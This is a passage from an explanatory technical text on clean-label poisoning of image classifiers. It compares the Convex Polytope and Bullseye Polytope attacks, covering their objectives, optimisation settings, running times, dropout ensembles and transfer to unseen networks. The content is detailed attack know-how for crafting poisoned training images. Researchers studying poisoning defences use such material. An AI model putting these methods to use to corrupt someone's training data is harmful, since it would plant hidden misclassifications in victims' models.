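In Aghakhani and colleagues' description, the loop also checks that the gradient step has lowered the loss before doing the projection. In exact arithmetic this check is unnecessary, because a step of this size always lowers a least-squares loss unless the gradient is already zero.

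### One coefficient update in numbers

In network A, the ships' features are 0.8 and 1.4, and the target's is 1.0. If both coefficients start at 0.5, the weighted average of the ships' features is 1.1, which is 0.1 above the target's.

The gradient is the error times each ship's feature, which gives 0.08 and 0.14. The norm $\|A^\top A\|$ is $0.8^2 + 1.4^2 = 2.6$, so the step size is 1/2.6, about 0.385. Subtracting the scaled gradient leaves coefficients of 0.469 and 0.446, which sum to only 0.915.

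*Projection onto the probability simplex* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) gives an exact method for finding the nearest point on the simplex. The method adds the same constant to every entry and sets any entry that is still negative to zero, choosing the constant so that the result sums to one. Here the constant is 0.042, and the new coefficients are 0.512 and 0.488. The weighted average moves from 1.1 to 1.093.

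With more poisons, some coefficients can become zero. If a gradient step produced 0.7, 0.5 and −0.1, the recipe would subtract 0.1 from each and set the negative result to zero, leaving 0.6, 0.4 and 0.

In the two-ship example, the error shrinks by only about 7% per round, so it takes 65 rounds to fall from 0.1 to below 0.001. Progress is slow because most of the gradient step lowers both coefficients by the same amount, and the projection cancels that part. Only the difference between the two reductions, about 0.023, changes the coefficients. The same probably happens with real poisons. Five pictures of ships are likely to have similar feature vectors, which make $\|A^\top A\|$ large and the step small, while the useful information is in how the vectors differ.

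Zhu and colleagues found that it helps to start each search from the previous iteration's coefficients, which are nearly right because the poisons have barely changed. They also judged that the search takes little computation compared with a pass through the networks, since it has only five unknowns, but Aghakhani and colleagues later measured it as by far the slowest part of the attack.

### Moving the poisons

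Once the coefficients are in place, the attacker can work out how each poison should move. In network $i$, the direction in which a small move of poison $j$'s feature vector lowers the loss fastest is

$$\frac{c_j^{(i)} \left( t^{(i)} - u^{(i)} \right)}{\|t^{(i)}\|^2}.$$

Any one network pushes all the poisons in the same direction, parallel to the line from the hull to the target, and pushes each in proportion to its coefficient. If the target's feature in network A were 1.6, beyond both ships, the best coefficients would be 0 and 1, and network A would push only the second ship. The first would move only if it had a nonzero coefficient in another network. Feature Collision instead pulls every poison straight towards the target, wherever the others are.

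Back-propagation, the standard method for computing gradients through a network, converts these pushes into pixel changes and adds them up over all the substitute networks. This requires a pass through each one, so Zhu and colleagues update the pixels only once before updating the coefficients again.

Clipping then enforces the budget. If a pixel value was 0.30 in the base image and the step raised it to 0.43, clipping sets it to 0.40. The objective isn't convex in the pixels, so the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best possible poisons.

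### The settings

Zhu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and ran at most 4,000 iterations for each set of five poisons, with a separate run for each of their 50 frog targets. The base images were always the first five ships in the victim's fine-tuning set. Their released script, *craft_poisons_transfer.py*, also has an option, off by default, to start from the ships nearest to the target.

They updated the pixels with Adam, an optimiser that keeps a running average of each variable's gradients and divides it by their typical recent size. They found that without this kind of averaging, the loss in the victim's network fluctuated a great deal, and that Adam converged more reliably than plain gradient descent.

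They set Adam's learning rate, which controls the size of its steps, to 0.04. They called this relatively large and explained that the networks had learned to have small gradients on images like those in the training set. That can't be the whole explanation, because Adam divides out the overall size of the gradients. The script rescales the images before optimising them, so a full step of 0.04 changes a pixel by about 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1. A pixel that kept moving in one direction would reach the limit on its change in about a dozen steps, so most of a long run must go into finding better combinations of changes within that limit.

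Zhu and colleagues updated the poisons using the gradient itself, whereas adversarial-example attacks with a limit on each pixel often use only its sign. Using only the sign moves every pixel by the same amount, whether its gradient is 0.001 or 1. This would make the poisons jitter late in the run, when the updates are small and their signs keep flipping.

When Schwarzschild and colleagues re-ran the attack on a single network, they kept the learning rate and the cap of 4,000 iterations, but stopped early if the loss fell to $10^{-6}$. At that loss, the distance from the target's feature vector to the hull is at most about 0.14% of the vector's length.

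### Why the poisons show less of the target

Feature Collision poisons can end up looking like the target, as the hook images containing parts of a fish did. Zhu and colleagues expected the looser objective to reduce this effect in Convex Polytope poisons, because no single poison has to match the target.

The algebra makes the difference precise. Zhu and colleagues describe the ensemble version of Feature Collision as the special case of their objective in which every coefficient is $1/k$. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that this is wrong, because Feature Collision optimises each poison separately. In one network, with poison features $p_1, \dots, p_k$ and plain average $\bar{p}$, the two are related by

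$$\frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|p_j - t\|^2 = \|\bar{p} - t\|^2 + \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|p_j - \bar{p}\|^2 .$$

The left side is the Feature Collision loss, apart from constant factors. The first term on the right is the Convex Polytope numerator with equal coefficients. The second measures how far the poisons are spread around their average, which Feature Collision penalises and Convex Polytope doesn't. For poisons at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and a target at (0, 0), the equation becomes 9 = 0 + 9, so the whole Feature Collision loss comes from spread that doesn't hurt the attack.

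As a rough count, suppose each of the 18 substitute networks had 512 features. A Feature Collision poison would have to match 9,216 feature values using only its own 3,072 pixel values. Under the hull condition, five poisons would jointly have to match the same number of feature values, using 15,360 pixel values plus the coefficients. Several of the real networks have more than 512 features, so neither attack is likely to meet its conditions exactly, but Feature Collision leaves each picture much less freedom.

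The evidence for the visual benefit consists of example pictures. Zhu and colleagues used each method to make poisons from five photographs of hooks and attack one photograph of a fish. Both attacks succeeded. The Feature Collision perturbations had a strongly regular structure with obvious fish shapes, while the Convex Polytope perturbations had almost no recognisable pattern. In a second set of pictures, poisons made from ships target two different frogs, and the Convex Polytope poisons again contain fewer traces of the target. For one frog, only the Convex Polytope poisons fooled the victim. For the other, both sets did, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that this noisier picture was an easier target because the frog was unusual.

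They call these results qualitative, which is fair, because they did not measure how much the poisons resembled the target or ask people to label the pictures or pick out the altered ones. Two or three examples can illustrate the expected effect, but they can't show how often it occurs.

It is also unclear whether Convex Polytope and Feature Collision had the same pixel limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues limited the change to each pixel in Convex Polytope but compared it to a version of Feature Collision that only penalised the total change. According to *Have You Poisoned My Data?* (2024), that penalty is too weak in practice to guarantee that a poison still looks like its label. If the hook images came from the penalised version, some of the fish visible in them may be due to the missing limit and not to the collision. However, Zhu and colleagues write that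 they set $\epsilon$ to 0.1 in all their experiments, which would put both attacks under the same limit.

A poison with fewer traces of the target can still be easy to notice, because noise can be visible even when it contains no trace of a frog.

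## Why does centring the target help, and why is it faster?

Convex Polytope has what Aghakhani and colleagues call an inherent flaw. Its loss measures only how far the target is from the hull. Once the target is inside the hull in some substitute network, that network's loss and gradient are zero, so nothing moves the target deeper.

Suppose two poisons have the feature vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the target is at (0.7, 0.3). With coefficients 0.7 and 0.3, the weighted average of the poisons is exactly the target. The residual is zero, so Convex Polytope does not move the poisons, although the target is more than twice as far from one as from the other. Bullseye Polytope instead measures the distance from the target to the plain average of the poisons, (0.5, 0.5). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, so the attack still moves them. If both move by (0.2, −0.2), their average reaches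 the target and the loss becomes zero.

A triangle shows why the target tends to end up at the edge of the hull in Convex Polytope. Suppose three poisons are at (−3, 0), (3, 0) and (0, −3), and the target is above them at (0, 1). The nearest point of the hull is (0, 0), halfway between the upper two poisons, so their coefficients are 0.5 each and the third poison's is 0. Convex Polytope moves the upper two poisons up to height 1 and stops, because the target is now on the edge. If the target sits any higher relative to the poisons in the victim's network, it is outside the hull. Bullseye Polytope moves the average of the poisons from (0, −1) to the target, so all three poisons move up by 2. The target is then inside the triangle, 1 unit from the nearest edge.

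Real attacks seldom reach zero loss, because five poisons would have to surround the target in 18 feature spaces at once. The flaw then takes a milder form. Convex Polytope shortens the distance from the target to the nearest point of the hull, whether that point is in the middle or beside a corner. Aghakhani and colleagues found that the coefficients started out equal but became uneven as soon as the run began, because the best coefficients give more weight to the poisons closest to the target. A poison with a coefficient of 0.05 then contributes only a twentieth of its movement to the weighted average, so it is of little use to the attacker.

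### Equal coefficients

Bullseye Polytope removes the choice of coefficients by fixing every one of them at $1/k$. With the notation used for Convex Polytope, the attack minimises

$$\frac{1}{2m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{\left\| t^{(i)} - \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j^{(i)} \right\|^2}{\| t^{(i)} \|^2}$$

over the pixels of the poisons, within the same perturbation budget. The extra $m$ in front only rescales the loss. Each iteration now has two steps instead of three: a gradient step on the pixels, then clipping. In any one network, all the poisons receive the same push in feature space, in the direction from their average to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues otherwise kept the settings of Convex Polytope.

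The "centre" in this attack is the poisons' average position, which can differ from the middle of their hull. If four poisons were at (0, 0) and a fifth at (5, 0), the hull would be a segment with its midpoint at (2.5, 0), but the average would be (1, 0). The loss is zero whenever the average equals the target, even if all the poisons are at the target, so it doesn't reward a large hull.

Fixing the coefficients makes the attacker's task harder on the substitute networks. In the toy example with network A (the sum of the two pixels) and network B (the first pixel minus the second), the two unaltered ships (0.2, 0.6) and (0.9, 0.5) already surround the target (0.6, 0.4) in both networks, so Convex Polytope needs no changes to them. Bullseye Polytope needs the average of the two ships, (0.55, 0.55), to become (0.6, 0.4), but a budget of 0.1 per pixel can lower the second value only to 0.45.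 Its best option is to raise the first pixel of each ship by about 0.096 and lower the second by 0.1. The average then misses the target by about 10% of the target's length in A and 2% in B.

Fixing the coefficients probably takes away little of the attacker's freedom, because there are many pixels left to adjust. In the main test, only 72 of Convex Polytope's 90 coefficients were free, since each set of five must sum to one. With the coefficients fixed, the attacker can still adjust all 15,360 pixel values.

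### How the three attacks are related

The formula that linked Feature Collision to Convex Polytope has a short proof, and it also shows where Bullseye Polytope belongs. Write $\bar{p}$ for the average of the poisons' feature vectors in one network. The gap between a poison and the target is

$$p_j - t = (p_j - \bar{p}) + (\bar{p} - t).$$

Now square the length of each side and add up over the poisons. The cross terms come to $2(\bar{p} - t) \cdot \sum_j (p_j - \bar{p})$, which is zero because deviations from an average always sum to zero. This leaves

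$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \|p_j - t\|^2 = k \, \|\bar{p} - t\|^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \|p_j - \bar{p}\|^2 .$$

The first term on the right is $k$ times the Bullseye Polytope loss, apart from the scaling by the target's length and a factor of one half. The Feature Collision loss is therefore the Bullseye Polytope loss plus a penalty on spread.

For the poisons at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the target at (0.7, 0.3), the Feature Collision loss is 1.16, of which 0.16 comes from the Bullseye term and 1.00 from the spread.

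The three conditions also become stricter in order. If every poison collides with the target, their average is on the target, and if their average is on the target, the target is in the hull. Neither implication holds in reverse. Zhu and colleagues mistook the case with every coefficient equal to $1/k$ for Feature Collision, but it is the attack that became Bullseye Polytope.

Every set of poisons that satisfies the Bullseye condition exactly also satisfies the Convex Polytope condition, so Bullseye Polytope looks like a special case of Convex Polytope. Aghakhani and colleagues stress that the losses still differ. Moving the target from the edge of the hull to the centre lowers the Bullseye loss but leaves the Convex Polytope loss at zero, so an optimiser that minimises the Convex Polytope loss might never centre the target.

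Since the Bullseye loss doesn't penalise spread, no single poison has to resemble the target. But Aghakhani and colleagues noticed that their attack adds visible noise to the pictures.

### The test of centring

Bullseye Polytope succeeded more often than Convex Polytope in its authors' tests. It centres the target, and it also removes the search for coefficients, which could go badly. In a 2021 talk, Aghakhani and colleagues asked whether the gain came from the bullseye idea itself or from a faster algorithm that allows better optimisation.

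To find out, Bullseye Polytope ran the attack with nine other lists of fixed coefficients. All nine versions skip the search, so any difference between them must come from the coefficients. The paper ranked the lists by *entropy*, $-\sum_j c_j \log_2 c_j$, which measures how evenly the weight is shared. It is 0 when one poison has all the weight and $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ when five poisons share it equally. The table gives all ten lists, each in descending order. Its last two columns are calculated from the coefficients and bear on why even weights might help.

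| Coefficients | Entropy | Smallest coefficient | Sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, then 0.025 four times | 0.67 | 0.025 | 0.81 |
| 0.8, then 0.05 four times | 1.12 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.06, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.50 | 0.02 | 0.41 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0 | 1.72 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 0.6, then 0.1 four times | 1.77 | 0.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, 0.05, 0.05 | 1.79 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.05, 0.05 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
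| 0.3, 0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15 | 2.27 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| 0.23, 0.22, 0.2, 0.18, 0.17 | 2.31 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 five times (Bullseye Polytope) | 2.32 | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Attacks with more even coefficients generally succeeded more often, especially against victims whose architecture was not among the substitutes. This is good evidence that the choice of coefficients matters and that the benefit doesn't come only from skipping the search for them.

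Aghakhani and colleagues also measured the coefficients that Convex Polytope chooses. Their average entropy settled at about 1.70, which is as uneven as if about 3.2 poisons shared the weight equally and the others had none. We can't infer Convex Polytope's expected performance from the table, though, because its coefficients vary between networks and targets, whereas each list of coefficients in the test was fixed.

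The test also can't show how even weights help. Uneven weights might place the target badly in the victim's network, or they might make it harder to bring the weighted average onto the target in the substitute networks. A poison with 90% of the weight, for example, must almost collide with the target by itself.

### Why equal weights might transfer better

Aghakhani and colleagues explain their result by saying that the further the target is from the hull's boundary, the less likely it is to fall outside when the victim's network rearranges the feature space. This holds in the plane, as the triangle shows, but it can't be the main reason in a 512-dimensional feature space. The hull of five poisons is so thin there that almost any shift takes the target out of it, however well centred it was.

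Centring can still protect against the part of the shift that runs along the hull, but if the shift is in a random direction, this protection would shorten the residual by about 0.4% at best. Shifts between related networks may follow the hull more closely than random shifts do, but nobody has shown that they follow it closely enough to matter.

A second explanation is that equal weights average out errors. To see how, take the ship class's lead over frog, $s(z)$, which was used to prove that a target inside the hull gets the poisons' label. For any coefficients that sum to one, the lead at the target is

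$$s(t) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j \, s(p_j) + (w_{ship} - w_{frog}) \cdot \Big( t - \sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j p_j \Big).$$

The first term is the weighted average of the poisons' leads. The second depends on how far the weighted average of the poisons has drifted from the target in the victim's network. The attack works against "frog" when the first term outweighs any negative contribution from the second.

The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from either paper. Suppose the attacker has placed the weighted average exactly on the target in the substitute networks. In the victim's network, each poison is off by an error $e_j$. Let the errors be independent of one another, zero on average, and of the same typical size, with an expected squared length of $\sigma^2$. The weighted average of the poisons is then off by $\sum_j c_j e_j$, which has an expected squared length of $\sigma^2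 \sum_j c_j^2$. Because the coefficients sum to one,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} c_j^2 = \frac{1}{k} + \sum_{j=1}^{k} \Big( c_j - \frac{1}{k} \Big)^2 ,$$

and this is smallest when every coefficient is $1/k$. With five equal weights the sum is 0.20. For the list with an entropy of 1.72, which is close to the average for Convex Polytope, it is 0.34, so equal weights make the typical error about 23% shorter.

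This estimate overstates the benefit of centring. The target's own feature vector also shifts in the victim's network, and no choice of coefficients reduces that shift. If the target's error is the same size as a poison's, the comparison becomes 1.20 against 1.34, and the total error is only 5% shorter. The poisons' errors are also unlikely to be independent, since all five poisons are pictures of ships that pass through the same network, and averaging doesn't reduce an error they all share.

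Equal weights help with the first term in a similar way when the victim's classifier labels a few of the poisons as frogs, which means those poisons have negative leads. This happened in most of the failed attacks. Suppose four poisons have a lead of 2 and the fifth has a lead of −1. The average lead is 1.4 with equal weights, but −0.4 if the fifth poison has 80% of the weight. The average would be 1.85 if the fifth poison had only 5% of the weight, but the attacker can't tell in advance which poison will fail.

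The table can be used to compare the two explanations. When all the poisons are equally far apart, the target's distance from the nearest face of the hull is proportional to the smallest coefficient. If that distance decided the outcome, the list with a zero would be the worst of the ten, because it puts the target on a face. The list that starts with 0.8 would do as well as two much more even lists, because all three have a smallest coefficient of 0.05. Success generally rose with entropy, and sorting by the sum of squares gives nearly the same order as sorting by entropy, which favours averaging. The evidence is not strong, because the trend had exceptions and both explanations lead to the same prediction for the most even lists.

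### Two arguments from theory

Aghakhani and colleagues also give two theoretical reasons for using a plain average. One comes from *kernel mean embedding*, which represents a probability distribution by the average of its members' feature vectors. If the features are rich enough, two distributions have the same average only when they are identical. The argument is that a deep network's features are very informative, so matching the average of the poisons amounts to shaping their whole distribution.

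The Bullseye loss is zero when the average of the poisons' feature vectors equals the target's feature vector. If the condition on the features held exactly, this would make the distribution of poisons identical to one containing only the target, so every poison would be a copy of the target. The attack can use pictures of ships only because a network's features are not rich enough to meet that condition.

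The other reason comes from *Deep Sets*, a 2017 paper by Manzil Zaheer and colleagues. Any function of a set whose result doesn't depend on the order of its items can be written as $\rho\big(\frac{1}{k} \sum_j \psi(x_j)\big)$, for some functions $\rho$ and $\psi$. The victim shuffles the training data, so the label that the trained classifier gives the target doesn't depend on the order of the poisons, and therefore depends only on the average of $\psi$ over them. Aghakhani and colleagues take this as a reason to set every coefficient to $1/k$.

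The gap is that $\psi$ need not be the network's feature extractor $\phi$. Suppose a support vector machine has one clean frog at (2, 1), and the target is at (2, 0). With poisons labelled "ship" at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), the boundary is the horizontal line at height 0.5, and the target is labelled "ship". If both poisons are at (0, 0) instead, the boundary runs halfway between (0, 0) and (2, 1), and the target is labelled "frog". The poisons' average is (0, 0) in both cases, so the average of the ordinary features doesn't determine the target's label. $\psi$ has to include more information, including something about how spread out the poisons are. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that their argument is not a formal theorem, though they consider it a reasonable approximation. The experiment with the ten lists supports equal weights much better than either argument does.

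### Running times

Aghakhani and colleagues timed both attacks on Nvidia Titan RTX graphics cards. Their results, in minutes per target, include BP-3x and BP-5x, versions of Bullseye Polytope that average three and five random dropout draws at each step.

| Test | Convex Polytope | Bullseye Polytope | BP-3x | BP-5x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear transfer, 5 poisons, 4,000 iterations | 1,002 | 47 | 88 | 141 |
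| End-to-end fine-tuning, 5 poisons, 1,500 iterations | 1,180 | 15 | 98 | not run |
| Linear transfer, 10 poisons, 800 iterations | 603 | 7 | not run | not run |

Nearly all the difference in running time comes from the search for coefficients. Convex Polytope needed roughly 17 hours for one target in linear transfer, and about 15 of those went on this step, which Zhu and colleagues had expected to take little computation.

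The 15 hours cover 4,000 iterations, each of which solves one small problem in each of 18 networks. That makes 72,000 problems at 0.75 seconds each, which is very slow for a problem with five unknowns. Aghakhani and colleagues traced the slowness to two operations, the projection onto the simplex and a check in every round that the new coefficients have lowered the loss. They thought the code could be improved, for example by checking less often, but did not change it because they wanted to avoid lowering the success rate and to keep the comparison fair.

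A faster version of the search looks possible. The matrix $A^\top A$ and the vector $A^\top t$ stay the same throughout a search, so a program could compute them once, and each round would then need only a few dozen multiplications and a projection of five numbers. The measured speed-up therefore depends partly on how the released code was written. Bullseye Polytope would still have the advantage of not needing the search.

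### Which speed-up is right?

The speed-ups that Aghakhani and colleagues report range from 7 to 86 times, mostly because they compare Convex Polytope with different versions of their attack. In linear transfer, Convex Polytope takes 21 times as long as the basic version, 11 times as long as BP-3x and 7 times as long as BP-5x. The first two figures come from the paper and the third from the talk. The "factor of 12" in the paper's abstract is for end-to-end fine-tuning, where Convex Polytope takes 1,180 minutes and BP-3x takes 98.

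The paper reports that the basic version took 15 minutes in end-to-end fine-tuning, but the correct figure is probably about 33. It describes Convex Polytope, which took 1,180 minutes, as "36x slower", whereas 1,180 divided by 15 is 79. A ratio of 36 would require about 33 minutes. The 98 minutes reported for BP-3x also suggest a figure of about 33, because three draws should take at most about three times as long as one. The speed-up of 10 to 36 times given in the paper's summary fits that figure as well.

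The ratio of 86 comes from the test with ten poisons, where Convex Polytope took 603 minutes and Bullseye Polytope took 7. Convex Polytope becomes much slower as poisons are added. At the rate of the main test, 800 iterations with five poisons would take about 200 minutes, so doubling the number of poisons tripled the time. Bullseye Polytope took roughly as long with ten poisons as with five.

Aghakhani and colleagues explain this by saying that Convex Polytope solves one problem per poison, so ten poisons need ten optimisations instead of five. Their own formula contradicts this, because the objective has one list of coefficients per network, and the algorithm in their appendix loops over the networks. Going from five poisons to ten doubles the number of unknowns in each problem but leaves the number of problems the same.

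More likely, each search needs more rounds. The step size is $1/\|A^\top A\|$, and if the poisons have similar feature vectors, this norm grows roughly in proportion to their number. Doubling the number of poisons would then halve the step size and about double the number of rounds, with somewhat more work in each. That could account for a threefold increase, although nobody seems to have counted the rounds.

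End-to-end fine-tuning makes Convex Polytope slower for a related reason. The attack has to surround the target in several layers of each network, which probably requires a separate search in each layer. An iteration took about 47 seconds, compared with 15 in linear transfer, even though the attack used 12 substitute networks instead of 18.

Running time also limits how well researchers can test an attack. Convex Polytope takes 1,002 minutes per target, or about 35 days on one graphics card for the 50 frogs in the main test. The basic Bullseye Polytope takes 39 hours for the same 50. Aghakhani and colleagues argue that anyone developing a defence needs this speed to collect enough data for reliable statistics.

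Later work supports that. In the September 2026 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues report that one attack on an Nvidia 4090 took 100 seconds with Bullseye Polytope, 40 seconds with Feature Collision and more than an hour with Convex Polytope. On two other types of card, Bullseye Polytope took 66 to 72 seconds and Feature Collision 60 to 63. These times are much shorter than those of 2020, partly because the attacks used one network instead of 18. On the 4090, a thousand attacks would take about 28 hours with Bullseye Polytope and at least six weeks with Convex Polytope. The study needed thousands of attacks, so Xu and colleagues left Convex Polytope out.

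## How do substitute networks stand in for the unknown one?

Both polytope attacks minimize a loss on networks that the attacker has trained, although only the loss on the victim's network matters. Zhu and colleagues argue that if the attacker could optimize the poisons on arbitrarily many networks of the victim's kind, the loss should also end up small on the victim's network. Memory limits make this impossible, so the attacker uses a small ensemble and varies it at random.

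Using substitute networks follows the same reasoning as ordinary machine learning. The attacker fits the poisons' pixels instead of a model's weights, with the substitute networks as training examples and the victim's network as the test example. With one substitute, the optimiser can adjust thousands of pixel values to exploit peculiarities of that network. A pixel change that lowers the loss in 18 networks is more likely to depend on something they have in common, which the victim's network probably shares if it is a similar kind of network trained on similar images.

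### What a new network inherits

This can go wrong if the attacker uses the toy networks A (the sum of the two pixels) and B (the first pixel minus the second). In both, the target already lies between the two unaltered ships. Suppose the victim's network, C, has the second pixel as its only feature. That feature is half the difference between A's and B's, so C contains no information that the attacker's networks lack. But in C the ships are at 0.6 and 0.5 and the target is at 0.4, so it is not between them.

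The hull condition fails in C because A and B need different coefficients. If one list of coefficients worked in both networks, the weighted average of the ships would match the target in both the sum and the difference of the pixels. It would then match in each pixel, and so in C.

The same holds for larger networks. Suppose one list of coefficients $c_j$ gives $t^{(i)} = \sum_j c_j p_j^{(i)}$ in every substitute network $i$, and the victim's features are a linear mixture of the substitutes' features, $\phi(x) = \sum_i M_i \phi^{(i)}(x) + b$ for some matrices $M_i$ and offset $b$. Then

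$$\sum_j c_j \, \phi(x_p^{(j)}) = \sum_i M_i \sum_j c_j \, p_j^{(i)} + b = \sum_i M_i \, t^{(i)} + b = \phi(x_t),$$

so the target is in the hull in the victim's network too. Bullseye Polytope sets every coefficient to $1/k$ in every network, so poisons with zero loss on the substitutes would also have zero loss on any such mixture. Convex Polytope has separate coefficients for each network and gets no such guarantee.

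Neither paper makes this argument, and it is only a rough guide. Real losses don't reach zero, and one network's features are not exact mixtures of other networks'. The argument also holds for any fixed coefficients, so it can't explain why equal coefficients did better than unequal ones. It does give the attacker a reason to use a varied ensemble, because a wider range of features makes it more likely that some mixture comes close to the victim's.

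### The two ensembles

Zhu and colleagues put together two ensembles of convolutional networks, the standard type of image classifier at the time, and Aghakhani and colleagues reused them.

| Ensemble | Architectures | Networks | Victim architectures outside the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger, for linear transfer | SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29-2x64d, DPN92, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet | 18 | ResNet18, DenseNet121 |
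| Smaller, for end-to-end fine-tuning | SENet18, ResNet50, ResNeXt29-2x64d, DPN92 | 12 | ResNet18, DenseNet121, MobileNetV2, GoogLeNet |

The attacker uses three networks of each architecture, trained with dropout probabilities of 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3. Both teams tested the poisons on eight victims, one for each architecture in the table. Every victim was trained without dropout, so even a gray-box victim differed from the attacker's networks in more than its random seed.

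The black-box victims were more similar to the substitutes than the term "black-box" implies. ResNet18 is a shallower relative of ResNet50, and DPN92 combines the connection patterns of ResNet and DenseNet, so both architectures held out in linear transfer had a close relative in the ensemble. In the main tests, the victims also learned from the same 48,000 images as the substitutes and used the same public training recipe apart from dropout, which left the architecture as the only major unknown. GoogLeNet is built from a different kind of block, and neither attack transferred well to it in end-to-end fine-tuning, where the ensemble did not include it.

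### Dropout as a source of extra networks

Dropout switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step. Users normally disable it after training, but Zhu and colleagues turn it on while making the poisons. In each iteration, every neuron in a dropout layer is off with probability $p$, and the outputs of the remaining neurons are multiplied by $1/(1-p)$. With $p = 0.2$, a neuron whose output is 2 gives 0 a fifth of the time and 2.5 otherwise, so its average is still 2.

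The typical deviation from that average is $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ times the neuron's output, which is 50% at $p = 0.2$ and about 65% at $p = 0.3$. Later layers reduce some of this noise by summing many neurons, but the same poison still gets a different feature vector each time.

Each pattern of missing neurons gives a slightly different network. A layer with 100 neurons has $2^{100}$ patterns, or about $10^{30}$, but the attacker stores only one set of weights, so Zhu and colleagues note that the extra networks take no extra memory. They put the dropout layers inside the residual-style blocks of most architectures and at the end of each block in GoogLeNet. They also trained each substitute with the dropout probability they later used when making the poisons, so it had already learned to classify with neurons missing.

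The extra networks that dropout creates vary much less than separately trained ones because they share the same weights. Aghakhani and colleagues claim only that dropout provides some of the variety of a larger ensemble.

There is little direct evidence that dropout helps. For one frog image, Zhu and colleagues tracked the loss on both the substitutes and the victims during the attack, with and without dropout. Dropout reduced the lowest loss that Feature Collision reached on the victims, and it greatly reduced Convex Polytope's loss on them. The loss on the victims is the right thing to measure, since a low loss on the substitutes alone could be overfitting. However, Zhu and colleagues present this result as a qualitative example, and they don't compare success rates with and without dropout.

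### Why Bullseye Polytope needs several draws

Aghakhani and colleagues found that dropout made the Bullseye Polytope loss fluctuate much more than the Convex Polytope loss. They explain that far fewer sets of poisons satisfy the Bullseye condition, and that these sets change during gradient descent each time dropout randomly removes different neurons.

Suppose two poisons are at (−3, 0) and (3, 0) and the target is at (0, 0), so both attacks have zero loss. One dropout draw then shifts both poisons 0.6 to the right. Their average is now (0.6, 0), and Bullseye Polytope pushes them left. If the next draw shifts them 0.6 to the left instead, it pushes them right. The target stays on the segment between the poisons both times, so if Convex Polytope fits its coefficients to the same draw, its loss is still zero and it pushes neither way.

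The remedy, used in BP-3x and BP-5x, is *multi-draw dropout*. In each iteration, the attacker computes the poisons' feature vectors $R$ times in each network, with different neurons dropped each time, and uses the average of each poison's $R$ vectors in the loss.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what this does. In one network, let $\mu$ be the position of the poisons' average over all possible draws, and let $V$ be the expected squared distance from $\mu$ in a single draw. If the target's feature vector $t$ is fixed and the draws are independent, the expected squared distance between the target and the average of $R$ draws is

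$$\|t - \mu\|^2 + \frac{V}{R}.$$

In the example, $\mu$ is on the target and $V$ is 0.36, so the expected squared distance is entirely noise. It is 0.36 with one draw and 0.12 with three.

Averaging also has a drawback. With one draw, the attacker can lower the expected loss by finding poisons whose average barely changes when neurons are dropped, since this makes $V$ smaller. That stability probably helps explain why dropout is useful for transfer. As $R$ grows, $V/R$ shrinks, so the attacker has less reason to seek stable poisons, and the loss becomes more like that of a single fixed network. The attacker could instead compute the loss for each draw and average the losses, which would make the gradient less noisy but keep all of $V$ in the expected loss. Aghakhani and colleagues do not compare the two methods.

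In end-to-end fine-tuning, three draws raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points over one draw. A fourth and fifth draw seem to add little. In linear transfer, five draws (BP-5x) were less than one point ahead of three (BP-3x) on average over the run, and took 60% longer.

Multiple draws did not improve Convex Polytope in Aghakhani and colleagues' experiments. This fits the example, because a condition that allows shifts along the hull leaves less noise to remove. The researchers always turned the feature off for Convex Polytope because it made an already slow attack much slower.

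### When the attacker lacks the victim's training images

So far the attacker has known exactly which images the victim's feature extractor was trained on. This is most plausible when the victim uses a public pre-trained network, but then the attacker may be able to download that network and have little need for substitutes. If the extractor is private, the attacker needs substitutes but often won't have the training images.

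Both teams therefore repeated the linear transfer test with different images for the substitutes. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, and the table identifies the images by their position in each class.

| Test | Substitutes' images | Victim's images | Shared images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, 50% | 1–2,400 | 1–4,800 | All of the attacker's, half of the victim's |
| Zhu and colleagues, 50% | 1–2,400 | 1,201–3,600 | Half of each |
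| Zhu and colleagues, 0% | 1–2,400 | 2,401–4,800 | None |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, 50% | 1,201–3,600 | 1–2,400 | Half of each |
| Aghakhani and colleagues, 0% | 2,401–4,800 | 1–2,400 | None |

Zhu and colleagues used the smaller ensemble for this test, and Aghakhani and colleagues used the larger one.

Zhu and colleagues found that Convex Polytope could still transfer when the substitute and victim networks shared no training images, even if the victim's architecture was not in the ensemble. The poisons worked better against large networks such as DPN92 and DenseNet121 than against smaller ones such as SENet18 and MobileNetV2. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because large networks overfit more to their training images. But they also conclude that the attack may remain powerful against a network that generalises well, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

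Aghakhani and colleagues report less favourable results. When the substitutes and victims shared no training images, both attacks succeeded only 20–25% of the time, averaged over the eight victims, and Bullseye Polytope was hardly better than Convex Polytope. When they shared half the images, both attacks did much better, and Bullseye Polytope led by 5.82 points with one draw, 8.56 with three and 9.27 with five. The victims and the amount of training data were the same in both tests, so the lack of overlap probably caused the drop. These results are harder to compare with the main test, where the networks had twice as many training images.

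The leads at 50% overlap are averages over all iterations of the attack, not differences at the end. Bullseye Polytope converged much faster, which would raise its average even if both attacks finished with the same success rate, so the leads reflect both speed and final success. They also come from only 50 frogs. One frog that changes from failure to success on all eight victims adds 2 points, so the lead of 5.82 points is equivalent to about three such frogs.

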